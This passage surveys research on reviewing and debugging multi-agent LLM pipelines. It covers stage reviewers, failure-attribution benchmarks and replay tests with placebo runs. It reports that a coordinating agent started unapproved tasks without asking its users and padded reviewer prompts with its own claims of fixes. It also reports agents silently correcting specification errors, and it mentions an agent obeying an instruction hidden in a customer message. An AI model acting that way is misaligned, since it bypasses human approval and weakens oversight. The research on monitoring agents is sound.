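Reliability was measured by fuzz testing, which feeds a program large amounts of random input and looks for crashes and hangs. The tests found 24 distinct failures, 19 in the existing human-written programs and five in the rebuilt ones. This is a good result for the pipeline as a whole, but it doesn't show how much the audits contributed, because there was no version of the pipeline without them. Fuzz testing also doesn't check whether the output is right, and a program can avoid a crash by doing less. For example, the rebuilt version of the shell *dash* avoided one crash because it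 rejects an unusual construct that the original tries to process.

### A reviewer with a fixed list of defects

The reviewer in Abdo and Brom's workflow mostly checks documents that come before the final product. The workflow starts with a record of the user's decisions, followed by a specification, a plan and a list of tasks, and the user must approve each document before the next stage begins. The reviewer can read files but not change them. Given a document's location and stage, it reads the document, its template and the earlier document it was meant to follow.

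The reviewer then looks for defects on a closed list for that stage, such as a technical claim without proof, a subjective criterion for success, or a task whose check can't be run as written. It grades each finding as blocking, serious or an observation. Under its instructions, "no defect found" is a legitimate answer and the expected one most of the time.

In practice, only five of the 111 surviving reports, which come from four projects, are clean. The reports contain 508 findings, 75 of them blocking. The first review reported a blocking defect in 15 of 20 documents, including every specification and every task list. The drafts may have been poor, or the reviewer may have flagged too much. Abdo and Brom didn't check which findings were real defects and had no comparison without a reviewer, so the reviewer's recall and false-rejection rate are unknown.

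The records also show that the reviewer often lacked its intended independence. In 39 of 81 recorded prompts, the coordinating agent added text, such as summaries of earlier findings and claims that it had fixed them. Abdo and Brom suggest having ordinary software write the prompt, containing only the document's location and stage, but they haven't tested this.

A correct finding also achieves little if nobody has to act on it. In one project, the reviewer reported that no one had approved four new tasks to replace the figures in a book. The coordinating agent edited the tasks and started them within two minutes without asking the users, who later ordered it to restore the original figures.

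### Checking a document claim by claim

A research paper or report can't simply pass or fail a test, because some of its claims may be right and others wrong. Yue, Ouyang and colleagues (2026), in *FactReview*, describe a system that checks machine-learning papers one claim at a time:

1. Extract the main claims, noting where each one appears and what evidence it needs. Split a claim that covers several tasks, datasets or measures into narrower ones.
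2. Collect evidence from the paper and related research, and check the paper's references.
3. If the paper's code is public, plan which parts to run, run them, and compare the results with the reported numbers.
4. If a run fails, repair it and try again, up to three times. Repairs may only fix the environment or the way the program starts, for example by installing a missing library or correcting a file path.
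5. Label each claim as supported, partially supported, in conflict with the evidence, or inconclusive.

Limiting what a repair may change is as important as limiting the number of attempts. If a repair changed the model, the data or the evaluation, the run would no longer test the paper's claim. If a run works but produces nothing that can be compared with the claim, the result is inconclusive.

The researchers tested the code-running part on 20 papers. Without repairs, it obtained usable evidence for 11 papers and verified 65 of 96 claims. Two rounds of repair raised these numbers to 13 papers and 79 claims, and a third round added nothing. Problems with the software environment were the most common cause of failure. Running the code influenced the verdicts more than any other single source of evidence. Without it, 17.0% of the claims in the wider evaluation received a different label.

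That evaluation shows little about whether the system would catch a false claim. It covered 463 claims from 35 papers, and human annotators had marked only 0.6% of them as in conflict with the evidence. Yue and colleagues leave the decision to accept or reject a paper to people.

### Why the reviewer needs the original task

All these audits need something to compare the output with. *Re-Derivability Decides What a Staged Agent Pipeline Recovers After an Upstream Fault* (Bu, Peng and colleagues, 2026) measured what happens when a reviewer doesn't have the original task. The pipeline in the study solves arithmetic word problems in four stages, which extract the facts, set up the calculation, compute the answer and format it. Each stage after the first sees only the previous stage's output.

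The researchers inserted a false intermediate step and a wrong answer into the first stage's output on each of 120 problems. They then added an inspector, which was given the original problem in one version but not in the other. They used four small open-weight models with extended reasoning turned off. The table shows the share of problems solved. The fault was present in all but the last column.

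| Model | No inspector | Inspector without the problem | Inspector with the problem | One direct call, no fault |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 20.8% | 20.8% | 81.7% | 83.3% |
| Qwen3-8B | 20.0% | 20.0% | 77.5% | 81.7% |
| Phi-4 | 18.3% | 17.5% | 78.3% | 77.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 13.3% | 5.8% | 41.7% | 51.7% |

Accuracy was 35.8 to 60.8 percentage points higher with an inspector that saw the problem than with one that didn't. Without the problem, the inspector had only the faulty message, which doesn't contain the information needed to correct it. It also lowered accuracy when there was no fault to find, by 19.2 points with Phi-4 and 13.3 points with Llama. This inspector could affect the pipeline's answers directly, unlike a reviewer that only reports.

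The inspector comparison was exploratory and wasn't one of the main tests in the analysis plan, but one of those tests supports the same conclusion. Showing the original problem to the three later stages, with no inspector, raised accuracy under the fault by 23.3 to 39.2 points. Replacing every word of the problem with a blank removed almost all of this gain, so the gain came from the information, not the longer prompt. Adding all the earlier stages' messages as well, including the faulty one, didn't improve accuracy further. Whether a reviewer should see the producer's full trajectory is a separate question from whether it should see the task.

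The last column of the table is a reason to ask whether the task needs a pipeline. Even without a fault, the four-stage pipeline's solve rate was 12.5 to 31.7 points lower than that of one direct call with three of the models, and the difference with Phi-4 wasn't statistically significant. A three-stage version did about as well as the direct call, but no split pipeline that Bu and colleagues tested reliably did better. An inspector that sees one of these problems can simply solve it again. It couldn't do so if the task were too long for one call or needed tools that only some stages can use.

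### When the specification is unclear or wrong

Having the original task doesn't help a reviewer if the task has two possible meanings. Shafique and colleagues found manuals that contradicted themselves, and tests that required behaviour the manual didn't mention. The agents weren't allowed to run the original programs, but the human operator was. When the documents didn't make clear how the new version should behave, the operator used the results of running the originals to decide.

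*ClarEval* (2026), which tests how coding agents handle ambiguous requests, reports that the most common failure when there is only one exchange is to guess a likely meaning without mentioning it. For example, an agent may take "clean up" to mean deleting every row with a missing value. Other agents notice that something is wrong but only ask for "more details", which doesn't tell the user what to decide. An escalation should name the conflicting readings and show how the result differs between them.

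A reviewer should also report errors in the specification, even ones that are easy to correct. *Agentic AI for Gravitational Wave Data Analysis* (2026) compared two coding agents that worked from the same specification, which contained three mistakes, including a command option that didn't exist. Codex reported the mistakes, while Claude Code corrected for them silently. Both approaches worked, but the silent correction left the specification wrong for the next run. The agents also interpreted a requirement for a signal-to-noise ratio "in [7,50]" differently, and neither pointed out the ambiguity. The study recommends requiring agents to report every departure from the specification, which would also give a reviewer a list of places to look.

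Sometimes the specification is clear but doesn't cover the case. *Reality Is the Final Verifier* (2026) gives the example of an agent that has processed thousands of refunds below $100 and should escalate its first four-figure one. It suggests the system could show a person counterexamples and ask for their judgement before revealing the agent's recommendation. If nobody is available, the agent should take only actions it can undo, such as working in an isolated copy, and wait for approval before doing anything else.

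Once a person has resolved a gap or ambiguity, the decision should go into the specification, or the next reviewer will face the same question. In Shafique and colleagues' pipeline, the design stage lists the gaps and ambiguities it finds in the manual and suggests a way to resolve each one. The operator's choices become part of the implementation plan, and the auditor checks the finished program against both the plan and the manual.

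## Can a model find the responsible stage by reading the record of a failed run?

An audit can show that an output is wrong without showing which stage made it wrong. The simplest way to find the responsible stage is to give a model the record of the failed run and ask. On the benchmark that most studies use, the best methods identify the responsible agent in about 70% of failed runs, but the responsible step in only a third to a half.

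### Where a failure shows and where it starts

A failure often becomes visible at a later stage than the one that caused it. In the refund example, the extraction stage records the wrong cap, but the wrong total first appears two stages later, in the script's output. Liao, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, call the visible mismatch the failure symptom. They distinguish it from the step that introduced the error, the steps that passed it on, and mistakes that a later step corrected.

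Their formal definition of the decisive step follows Who&When, a benchmark from 2025. Let *Z*(*τ*) be 1 if the run *τ* fails and 0 if it succeeds. Let *τ̃*(*i*) be the run that results from correcting step *i* and letting everything after it unfold from there. The decisive step is then

*i*\* = min { *i* : *Z*(*τ̃*(*i*)) = 0 },

and the responsible agent is the one that acted at step *i*\*. The formula takes the minimum, meaning the earliest such step, because several corrections may each rescue the run. Correcting either the rules table or the script would give the right refund total of $650, and the table comes first.

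In *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) define the responsible step differently for their benchmark, TraceElephant, as the earliest step after which every possible continuation fails. If a later agent is supposed to catch a mistake, the run can still succeed until that agent misses it, so that agent is responsible.

Suppose the refund pipeline had a checker that compared the rules table with the policy and missed the wrong cap. The extraction stage is responsible under the Who&When definition, but the checker is responsible under the TraceElephant definition. A reviewer needs to identify the extraction stage to repair this run, while a developer who wants to prevent similar failures may learn more from the checker's missed error.

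In real logs, the responsible step can be harder to identify. *ReCast* (2026), which trains a model to rank the steps of a failed run, describes a case in which a missing Google Maps key blocks a check at step 7. The agent then makes unverified claims at step 8. The model ranks step 8 highest, although the trouble began at step 7.

### Three ways to read a log

Who&When contains 184 failed runs, and experts agreed on the labels over several rounds. In 58 runs the agents belong to Magentic-One, a team that people designed by hand, and these runs average 52 steps. The other 126 come from teams that software assembled automatically, and they average about nine steps. The benchmark's creators tested three procedures:

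- All at once. The model reads the whole log and names an agent and a step. In a long log it can overlook a small early mistake, or choose the step where the failure becomes obvious.
- Step by step. The model reads one more step at a time and stops at the first one it considers the decisive error. It has to judge each step before seeing the consequences, so it may stop at a harmless slip or pass over the real error.
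- Binary search. The model decides which half of the log contains the error, discards the other half, and repeats. It can't recover from a wrong choice. A log of 128 steps takes seven choices, so a model that makes each one correctly 80% of the time would reach the right step in only about 21% of cases.

The table gives the accuracies, in percent, that Liao and colleagues list for these procedures. The model didn't have the correct answer to the task.

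| Procedure | Long runs: agent | Long runs: step | Short runs: agent | Short runs: step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random guess | 12.0 | 4.2 | 29.1 | 19.1 |
| All at once | 48.3 | 5.2 | 59.5 | 15.9 |
| Step by step | 34.3 | 6.9 | 28.3 | 17.8 |
| Binary search | 36.2 | 6.9 | 30.1 | 16.6 |

Reading the whole log at once is clearly better than guessing for naming the agent, but none of the three procedures is much better than chance for naming the step. The 19.1% figure for random guessing is probably too high, since Naagarajan and Streif (2026) calculate 12.0% from the lengths of the runs in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*. But always naming the first step of a short run scores 15.9%, the same as reading the whole log at once.

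The software around the model can also cause errors. Naagarajan and Streif ran the benchmark's step-by-step code with a small model that had been given the task's correct answer. It found the right step in 4.0% of the short runs, compared with a published figure of 25.5%. The code recognised an error only if the model's reply began with a fixed phrase, but the small model often answered in another form or flagged no error.

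A reviewer that returns work to a stage may not need to identify the exact step that caused the failure. If each stage is a single agent, the reviewer only needs to identify the responsible agent.

### What the log leaves out

The logs in Who&When contain what each agent wrote but not everything it received. An agent that seems careless may have responded sensibly to a bad input, and a reader can't tell which happened from the outputs alone. Chen and colleagues judged that in at least 21% of the benchmark's cases, a developer couldn't reliably find the cause from the log.

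TraceElephant therefore records each step's full input, along with the agents' instructions, the system's design and the tool results. It contains 220 failed runs from three systems, including Magentic-One and the coding agent SWE-Agent, whose planning and tool-using parts count as separate components. Chen and colleagues tested the three Who&When procedures, an agent that could search the record, and a version of that agent that could also rerun parts of the system to check its conclusions. The table shows accuracy in percent, with and without the task's correct answer provided.

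| Method | With answer: component | With answer: step | Without answer: component | Without answer: step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All at once | 62.2 | 28.1 | 58.0 | 22.7 |
| Step by step | 60.9 | 16.7 | 54.0 | 12.5 |
| Binary search | 38.9 | 12.9 | 37.4 | 9.1 |
| Agent that searches the record | 65.9 | 30.3 | 59.1 | 26.1 |
| The same agent, with reruns | 66.7 | 33.3 | 60.6 | 27.6 |

The columns without the answer are closer to a reviewer's normal situation. When Chen and colleagues gave the searching agent only the outputs, its accuracy fell from 66% to 54% in identifying the responsible component and from 30% to 17% in identifying the step. Storing each stage's input, which run replay already requires, therefore makes attribution easier too.

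Early errors are hard to find even with a full record. In Magentic-One's runs, the method found 8% of the decisive steps in the earliest third, 19% in the middle third and 52% in the latest third. Chen and colleagues suggest that a bad plan may leave no visible sign until later steps fail, while a late error often comes with a failed command or conflicting evidence.

### Tracing errors and training models

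The best recent results on Who&When come from methods that do more than ask a model for its opinion of the log. Liao and colleagues' method, EMFA, works in five steps:

1. Find the step where the failure shows, such as the final answer.
2. Turn the log into a graph of which steps used information from which earlier steps.
3. Follow the graph backwards from the symptom, then go through the relevant steps in order and mark where a mistake enters, spreads, changes or gets corrected. Separately, look for loops in which agents repeat themselves without progress.
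4. Choose up to two suspects from the spreading errors and up to two from the loops.
5. Ask a model whether correcting each suspect would have rescued the run, and select one. The model only reasons about this and doesn't rerun anything.

With GPT-4o, EMFA identified the right agent in 74.1% of the long runs and 66.7% of the short ones, and the right step in 32.8% and 50.0%, respectively. When a model chose the suspects directly from the log, with EMFA's final stage unchanged, the right step was identified in 19.0% of the long runs and 29.4% of the short ones, so tracing the error accounts for much of the gain.

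EMFA's lead over other methods is less certain. There are only 58 long runs, so its advantage of 3.45 percentage points over the previous best step accuracy amounts to two runs. Naagarajan and Streif list a published score of 51.6% on the short runs for RAFFLES, which Liao and colleagues didn't include in their comparison. EMFA also relies on rules for dividing responsibility, for example between whoever wrote a plan and the agent that carried it out, and these rules may partly reproduce the annotators' habits. Three newer open-weight models did worse than GPT-4o in the same method, which suggests that a stronger model won't automatically improve the result.

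A second approach is to train a model for attribution. *AgenTracer* describes an 8-billion-parameter model trained on failures with known causes. The researchers either identified the causes by changing steps and replaying the run, or planted the faults themselves. The model outperformed much larger general models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4, by up to 18.18% on Who&When. In Liao and colleagues' comparison, its step accuracy was 20.7% on the long runs and 37.3% on the short ones.

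*ASCon* (Jiang, Ran and colleagues, 2026) trains a model to estimate how likely each agent and step is to be at fault, without writing an explanation. The model converts each step's text into a list of numbers and combines it with information from the neighbouring steps, treating earlier and later ones separately. The earlier steps help show whether a step is wrong, and the later ones show its effects. The model then summarises each agent from that agent's own steps and adds the summary back to each step before making its estimates.

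On TracerTraj, the dataset from the AgenTracer paper, ASCon named the right agent in 81.0% of cases and the right step in 63.3%. Because the scores come from that dataset, they aren't grounds for ranking ASCon above EMFA. On the same test, AgenTracer found the right step in 22.4% of cases and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a general model, in 32.7%. ASCon's step accuracy ranged from 52.8% on code to 74.6% on mathematics. A trained model has an advantage when the test runs resemble its training data, so a team can't assume the same accuracy on its own pipeline.

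Planting faults allows much larger tests. *Who&When Pro* (2026) contains 12,326 failed runs based on 26 benchmarks. Each was made by replaying a successful run exactly up to a chosen step and then injecting an error, so the fault's location is known without asking annotators. However, an injected error may not resemble the mistakes that agents make on their own.

Scores are comparable only when the methods used the same runs, the same definition of the responsible step and the same information. Liao and colleagues' Who&When figures roughly meet this condition, although they combine published results with new runs. TraceElephant differs in all three respects, so its scores are not comparable with those figures. All these tests start with runs that are known to have failed, whereas a reviewer may wrongly reject a good run and then be asked to explain why it failed.

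### Do most failures begin with the plan?

*Traceability and Accountability in Role-Specialized Multi-Agent LLM Pipelines* examined where errors start in a pipeline with a planner, an executor and a critic. It attributes the "vast majority" of unrecoverable failures to the planner, but gives no percentage. It does show how often each model made an error as planner, in percent:

| Planner | Programming questions | Logic questions | Exam questions |
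|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.8 | 15.2 | 7.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 3.9 | 22.0 | 13.4 |
| GPT-4o | 11.0 | 28.6 | 40.5 |

All three planners did best on programming. GPT-4o did worst on the exam questions, and the other two did worst on the logic questions.

The study's method of assigning blame favours the conclusion that the planner is at fault. If the planner was right and the executor wrong, and the critic didn't correct the error, the executor gets the blame. If the executor was right and the critic changed the answer to a wrong one, the critic gets the blame. If all three were wrong, the planner gets the blame, even though the executor and critic also saw the question and could have corrected the answer. Under the TraceElephant definition, the critic would be responsible for many of those failures.

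The distribution is different in TraceElephant's own runs, where agents that browse the web, handle files or edit code account for roughly half of the failures, and planners and coordinators for 18% to 29%. The tasks differ as well as the definitions. On a multiple-choice question, the planner already proposes an answer, so a wrong plan is nearly the same as a wrong answer. On a web task, the later agents have many more chances to make new mistakes.

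The multiple-choice format also makes attribution unusually easy, because each stage produces a letter that ordinary software can compare with the correct one. A reviewer in a real pipeline rarely has the correct answer, but it can sometimes check a stage separately, for example by comparing the refund table with the policy. Such a check is better evidence than a model's judgment from reading the whole log.

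### Is there a single right step?

Accuracy scores count only the labelled answer as correct, but annotators don't always agree on the label. On TraceElephant, their agreement before discussion was 0.72 for the component and 0.64 for the step, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. *TrajAudit* (2026), which covers coding agents, reports 0.78 for the step on a similar scale. Its annotators also corrected the labelled steps and resumed the runs. This can support a label, but it can't show that the step was the only cause.

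Many failed runs contain several errors. In TRAIL, a set of agent runs that Naagarajan and Streif also examined, 81.1% of the 143 runs have more than one marked error, and the average is about four. If the scoring accepts only one step, a method that names another equally good place for a repair gets no credit. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) accepts several failure-inducing steps and also scores the explanation, including what the agent should have done. That is closer to what a producer needs from a reviewer, but the scores depend on another model's judgement.

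A method can also get a high score without reading the log. Naagarajan and Streif examined failed runs in which agents served simulated airline and retail customers. On three sets of these runs, always naming the last step was right 67%, 88% and 96% of the time. None of the models they tested on these sets did as well.

This is mostly because of how the failures were labeled. Success in these tasks depends on the final state of a database, and in most of the failures the agent stopped or handed the customer to a person before making the required change. Naagarajan and Streif looked for a point of no return by cutting each run at every step and checking whether the correct actions could still produce the right database. In a collection of 596 failures, only 66 (11.1%) had such a point. For the others, the rule was to label the point where the agent gave up, which is usually at or near the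 end of the run.

When Naagarajan and Streif kept only failures with a confirmed point of no return, the advantage disappeared. The best of three fixed rules (always first, always middle or always last) scored 44.2%, and random guessing scored 42.5%. This subset is a poor test of how well a model reads a log because it has only 38 runs, and many have just one or two steps, which makes guessing correctly easy.

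The labels for the other failures may still be useful. Under the Who&When definition, giving up may well be the decisive step, since the agent might have succeeded if it had carried on. But a model that hasn't been told this convention will look for something else. In the airline runs with at least six steps, GPT-4o chose one of the first two steps in 18 of 32 cases, apparently looking for an early cause. When Naagarajan and Streif told another model, Mistral Small, that giving up counted as the decisive step, its accuracy rose from 41% to 85% on one set and from 5% to 31% on another.

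The share of failures with a point of no return also depends on how one defines recovery. Naagarajan and Streif applied the known correct patch after each step a coding agent took. They found that 7.6% of the failures had a point of no return when recovery meant that the repaired program passed its tests, and 52.4% did when it meant only that the patch could still be applied.

The shortcut of always naming the last step doesn't work everywhere; it is right only 12% of the time on the long Who&When runs. On the short runs, though, always naming the second step scores 26.0%, slightly more than the best result that the benchmark's creators reported. Naagarajan and Streif therefore recommend reporting how far a method beats the best rule that ignores the log's content.

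Several newer methods pass this test. Six of the ten published results that Naagarajan and Streif checked were clearly better than the best of their three fixed rules, including RAFFLES's and, on the short runs, AgenTracer's. EMFA, which they didn't check, names the right step in 50.0% of the short runs, compared with 26.0% for always naming the second step. It still names the wrong step in two-thirds of the long runs.

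## How can a suspected cause be tested by changing it and running on?

Reading the log can suggest which step caused a failure, and replaying the run can test that hypothesis. The tester restores the state just before the suspected step, replaces the agent's action, lets the same agent continue by itself, and checks whether the task now succeeds. Because plain reruns sometimes succeed too, the tester also needs a placebo replay, which restores the same state and repeats the original action.

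### Subtracting the placebo

Canale and Soulis (2026), in *ReplayRCA*, turned this comparison into a score. For a replacement action *a′* at step *t*, where the agent originally took action *aₜ*, the score is

*ρ̂*(*t*, *a′*) = (1/*k*) Σ *Yⱼ*(*t*, *a′*) − (1/*k*) Σ *Yⱼ*(*t*, *aₜ*).

*Yⱼ* is 1 if the *j*th continuation succeeds and 0 if it fails, and *k* is 5 for both the replacement and the placebo. The score is the success rate with the change minus the success rate without it, in percentage points.

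In this version of the invented refund pipeline, the planning stage can open the shop's policy but seldom does. The reviewer changes the cap in the rules table from $50 to $500 and runs the later stages five times. Four runs end with the correct total of $650, and one fails because of an unrelated mistake in the script. As a placebo, the reviewer then restores the original table and runs the later stages five more times. One of these runs also ends with $650, because the planner happens to check the policy. The score is 4/5 minus 1/5, or +60 percentage points. Without the placebo runs, the reviewer would have credited the change with 80 points.

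Ten runs are still a small sample. If the cap made no difference and five of the ten runs succeeded, at least four of those successes would come from runs with the changed table about 10% of the time by chance. A benchmark can average over many failures, but a reviewer judging a single failure may need more continuations.

In one of Canale and Soulis's runs, an agent took 44 steps to handle a complaint about late deliveries. The only fault was a missing or incomplete email to the customer. Thirteen models each proposed one change:

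| Proposed change | Models | Success after change | Success after placebo | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step 43: send a different email | 7 | 5/5 | 1/5 | +80 |
| Step 43: send a different email | 2 | 4/5 | 1/5 | +60 |
| Step 34: look up a certain order | 2 | 3/5 | 0/5 | +60 |
| Step 34: look up another order | 1 | 1/5 | 0/5 | +20 |
| Step 42: change the amount of a refund | 1 | 0/5 | 3/5 | −60 |

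The agent's chance of recovering by itself differed even between neighbouring steps, so the placebo has to start at the same step as the change. A wrong diagnosis can also do damage. In the last row, the refunds were already correct, and changing one made every continuation fail.

### Thirteen models and 62 failures

The runs come from OpsWorld, a simulated back office for an online retailer, where agents issue refunds, cancel orders, email customers and correct stock records. The tasks contain traps, such as an outdated policy or an innocuously titled memo that changes the promised delivery dates. In the hardest tasks, some facts appear only in images, as handwriting or a QR code. Ordinary software compares the final records with the expected ones, down to the cent, so no model judges success. Before each test, the software repeats the recorded actions and confirms that every observation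 matches the original exactly.

Canale and Soulis kept only repeatable failures, in which an agent failed at least two of three attempts at a task and then succeeded in at most one of five placebo replays from its first irreversible action. This left 62 failed runs by three small models, averaging 66 steps.

Each of the 13 diagnosing models was shown the task, the tools and the whole run, and was told that the run had failed but not why. It had to name one step and one replacement action. The software deleted or shortened most free text in the replacement to keep the diagnosing model from sending the agent a plan.

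Grok 4.7 had the highest score, +51.3 points, and Claude Haiku 5.5 the lowest, +32.3. None of the 78 pairwise differences between models was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons, so the ranking is unreliable. Five of the failures remained unrepaired in every model's continuations. Runs with three or more kinds of error in the final records averaged only +13.4 points, probably because one action often can't undo several mistakes.

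Subtracting the placebo result changed the ranking. DeepSeek V4 Pro's changes led to success in 53.2% of continuations, the fourth-highest rate, but its score after the subtraction was +42.3, which ranked ninth. This was because it had more often chosen steps from which the agent could recover without help.

Limits on reasoning also affected the scores. Each model had a shared budget of 64,000 tokens for its reasoning and answer. The Claude models could use up this budget at their top reasoning setting, so Canale and Soulis ran them at a lower one. Claude Haiku 5.5 gained 15.2 points when they gave it a larger budget and its top setting, so the other Claude scores may also be too low. Other models ran out of tokens on fourteen answers, which scored zero. Seven of these came from Gemini 3.8 Flash, which would have ranked first if only its valid answers had counted.

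Always choosing the last step worked well on some labelled datasets but lowered the score here. GPT-6.1 Sol scored +45.2 when it could choose any step and +28.1 when it had to act at the last one. Agreement with other models was also a poor predictor of repair performance. GPT-6 Astra chose the most popular step more often than any other model, in 87% of runs, but ranked eighth for repair.

The diagnosis of a failure can change from one attempt to the next. Canale and Soulis had GPT-6 Luna diagnose all 62 failures twice. Its average score changed only from +37.1 to +33.5, but it chose a different step in 26% of the runs, and its scores on individual runs differed by 21 points on average. A reviewer could ask for several diagnoses and test each one, though this would cost more.

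### Explaining a failure and preventing one

Canale and Soulis also tested models as live supervisors. The supervisor follows a run step by step without knowing how it ends. Before each irreversible action, such as a refund or an email, it can either allow the action or replace it. It can intervene only once per run, and doing so deducts 5 points. The 87 runs are the 62 failures and 25 runs that were going to succeed.

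Gemini 3.8 Flash came first with a net score of +29.1 points, and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, a small open-weight model, was close behind at +27.5. GPT-6.1 Sol came last of the five supervisors at +18.1, although it had been among the best at diagnosing failures afterwards. Four of the supervisors had done both jobs, and the next table compares their scores on the 62 failing runs, before any deduction for intervening.

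| Model | Diagnosis afterwards | Live supervision |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | +47.1 | +45.5 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | +45.2 | +30.6 |
| GPT-6 Luna | +37.1 | +32.9 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | +32.3 | +35.5 |

Only GPT-6.1 Sol's drop is statistically significant. In 81% of its live interventions on failing runs, GPT-6.1 Sol made the agent read a document or an order instead of correcting the pending action, compared with 41% to 48% for the other supervisors. It also tended to intervene early, so the agent still had to make the important decision itself afterward and could repeat its mistake. GPT-6.1 Sol also wrote the least at each check, about 1,000 tokens, compared with about 5,900 and 8,700 for the two leaders.

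One model out of four is weak evidence for a general gap between the two skills, but it's a good reason to test a live reviewer on live decisions. The supervisors intervened needlessly in one to eight of the 25 good runs and did almost no harm, because the agents usually finished the task anyway. In another environment, agents may finish less often after a needless intervention.

### Editing messages and plans

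Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *DoVer*, describe an earlier system, which changes what a coordinating agent tells the other agents. It works in four steps:

1. Split the log into attempts. Each attempt consists of a plan and the actions that follow from it, and a new plan starts a new attempt.
2. For each attempt, ask a model which agent and step went wrong, and why.
3. Turn this hypothesis into an edit of the plan or of an instruction to another agent.
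4. Restore the saved state at that step, apply the edit and run the system from there three times.

A hypothesis counts as validated if at least two of the three runs succeed. If fewer succeed but the agents carried out the edit in at least two runs, the hypothesis is partially validated if they got about one milestone further towards the answer, and refuted if they got no further. The remaining cases are inconclusive. A model judges the progress and whether the agents carried out the edit.

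On 99 attempts at questions from GAIA, a benchmark for general assistants, DoVer validated 16% of the hypotheses, partially validated 5%, refuted 21% and left 58% inconclusive. The inconclusive share was 29% on 63 attempts at easier GAIA questions. The edited runs succeeded 17.6% of the time on the harder set, 27.5% on the easier one and 49.0% on mathematics problems in a different agent framework.

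In one refuted case, the model attributed the failure to the browsing agent not finding a data file, and told it to open the file. The agent had already opened it, and opening it again changed nothing. In an inconclusive case, the edit told the agent to jump to the bottom of a web page, but the agent had no tool for this, so it scrolled down one screen. After Ma and colleagues added the tool and improved the handling of PDF files, DoVer's edits could solve three tasks that had been inconclusive. An edit that the agents can't carry out may therefore be a sign of a missing tool.

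Ma and colleagues also found that several different edits could each make the same failed run succeed. A long run often contains several attempts, each with its own strategy and mistake, and correcting any one attempt may be enough. They reviewed 29 labelled runs from Who&When and considered the label uncertain in 14. In nine of those 14, separate attempts had failed at separate points.

DoVer's success rates are probably higher than a reviewer could expect in practice, because the model that writes the edits sees the correct answer, which a reviewer normally doesn't have. The tests also had no placebo, so some of the successes may be luck. Ma and colleagues tried two methods that criticise and revise the final answer, one of which let the agents run for another round, and neither rescued any of the 26 failed runs in the harder GAIA set. This suggests that intervening earlier helps, but it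 doesn't replace a placebo from the same step.

### Redrawing a decision and sharing the blame

*Causal Agent Replay* describes a way to test a step without proposing a correction. The method keeps the earlier actions unchanged, has the same model decide the step again, and lets the run continue. It repeats this many times and measures how often the bad outcome returns.

A fall in the failure rate is hard to interpret by itself, because redrawing an early decision also redraws all the later ones. A harmless first step can seem important only because the agent gets another chance to avoid a mistake at step five. The method therefore selects the latest step at which redrawing still makes a clear difference, on the grounds that the failure is settled after that. For example, if a support agent obeys an instruction hidden in a customer's message, the selected step is the one where it decides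 to issue a refund, because the call to the refund tool only carries out that decision. The decisive step, by contrast, is the earliest one whose correction rescues the run, so the two rules can give different steps.

Some failures happen only when two steps both go wrong. For these, *Causal Agent Replay* uses the Shapley value, a formula from game theory for dividing a joint result among its contributors. In one test, a simulated run fails only if steps A and B are both wrong, and each is wrong 30% of the time when redrawn. The calculation for step A goes as follows:

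- With both steps redrawn, the run fails 9% of the time (0.3 × 0.3).
- With one step kept at its original mistake and the other redrawn, it fails 30% of the time.
- With both mistakes kept, it always fails.
- Keeping A's mistake therefore adds 0.21 to the failure rate if B is redrawn (0.30 − 0.09) and 0.70 if B's mistake is kept (1 − 0.30).
- The average of 0.21 and 0.70 is 0.455, which is A's share.

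B's share is the same, and the two shares add up to 0.91, the whole difference between a 9% failure rate and certain failure. The program estimated them at 0.44 and 0.45, and gave about zero to a third step that played no part. Testing each step only with the other's mistake in place would give each 0.70, and the total of 1.40 would count some of the blame twice.

The number of combinations doubles with each added step, so the program samples them instead of testing them all. The accuracy tests used only small simulated systems with known causes, and the method doesn't cover tools that change outside systems. The arithmetic works, but there's no evidence yet on how well the method finds causes in real agent runs.

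### The smallest change that works

*CausalFlow* (Bonagiri, Borkar and colleagues, 2026) looks for a minimal repair to a failed run. For each step, a model writes three slightly edited versions, and the system works out the later steps for each. A step counts as responsible for the failure if at least one of its edited versions leads to success. Among the successful versions, the system keeps the one that changes the fewest tokens.

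The system repaired 555 of 1,299 failures, or 42.7%, but it checked most of those repairs without running them:

| Task | Failures | Repaired | How the system checked the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics | 330 | 52.4% | a model predicted the outcome |
| Programming | 488 | 41.2% | it ran the code |
| Hard web questions | 146 | 21.9% | a model predicted the outcome |
| Medical web questions | 335 | 44.5% | a model predicted the outcome |

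Only the 201 programming repairs were checked by real execution. Bonagiri and colleagues checked a sample of the web repairs by hand and estimated true rates of 19.9% for the hard questions and 38.4% for the medical ones. In programming, where the check is strongest, having the model criticise and rewrite its whole answer repaired 80.3% of its failures, though with larger edits.

The model that wrote the repairs was also given the correct answer and told not to use it directly. In a separate test without the answer, the share of proposed repairs that worked fell from 62.6% to 41.4% on the hard web questions but rose from 54.3% to 60.6% on programming. A reviewer without the answer is therefore likely to produce fewer working repairs on tasks that involve searching for information.

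The mathematics result has another weakness. The agent had to write its work in a fixed structure so that single steps could be replaced, which lowered its initial accuracy to 75.0%, from 88.1% when the model was asked directly. The repairs only brought it back to 88.1%.

### A useful place to intervene may not be the original cause

If a change rescues a run more often than the placebo does, intervening at that point works, but the failure may have begun elsewhere. In an example from Canale and Soulis, an agent skips the policy at step 5 and issues the wrong refund at step 40. Making the agent read the policy or correcting the amount at step 40 can each rescue the run, and either change would earn a high score.

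To find the original cause, the reviewer also has to compare each artifact with its own input, as in the refund example. *Which Failure Does an Intervention Repair?* (2026) records the earliest source error separately from whether an intervention improved the result. *Lost in Recovery* (2026), which covers agents that operate a computer through its screen, likewise identifies the step where the error occurred separately from the step where the agent should resume.

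If changing a step doesn't fix the run, the step may still have caused the failure. The replacement may have been wrong, the agent may not have carried it out, or a later mistake may have spoiled the result.

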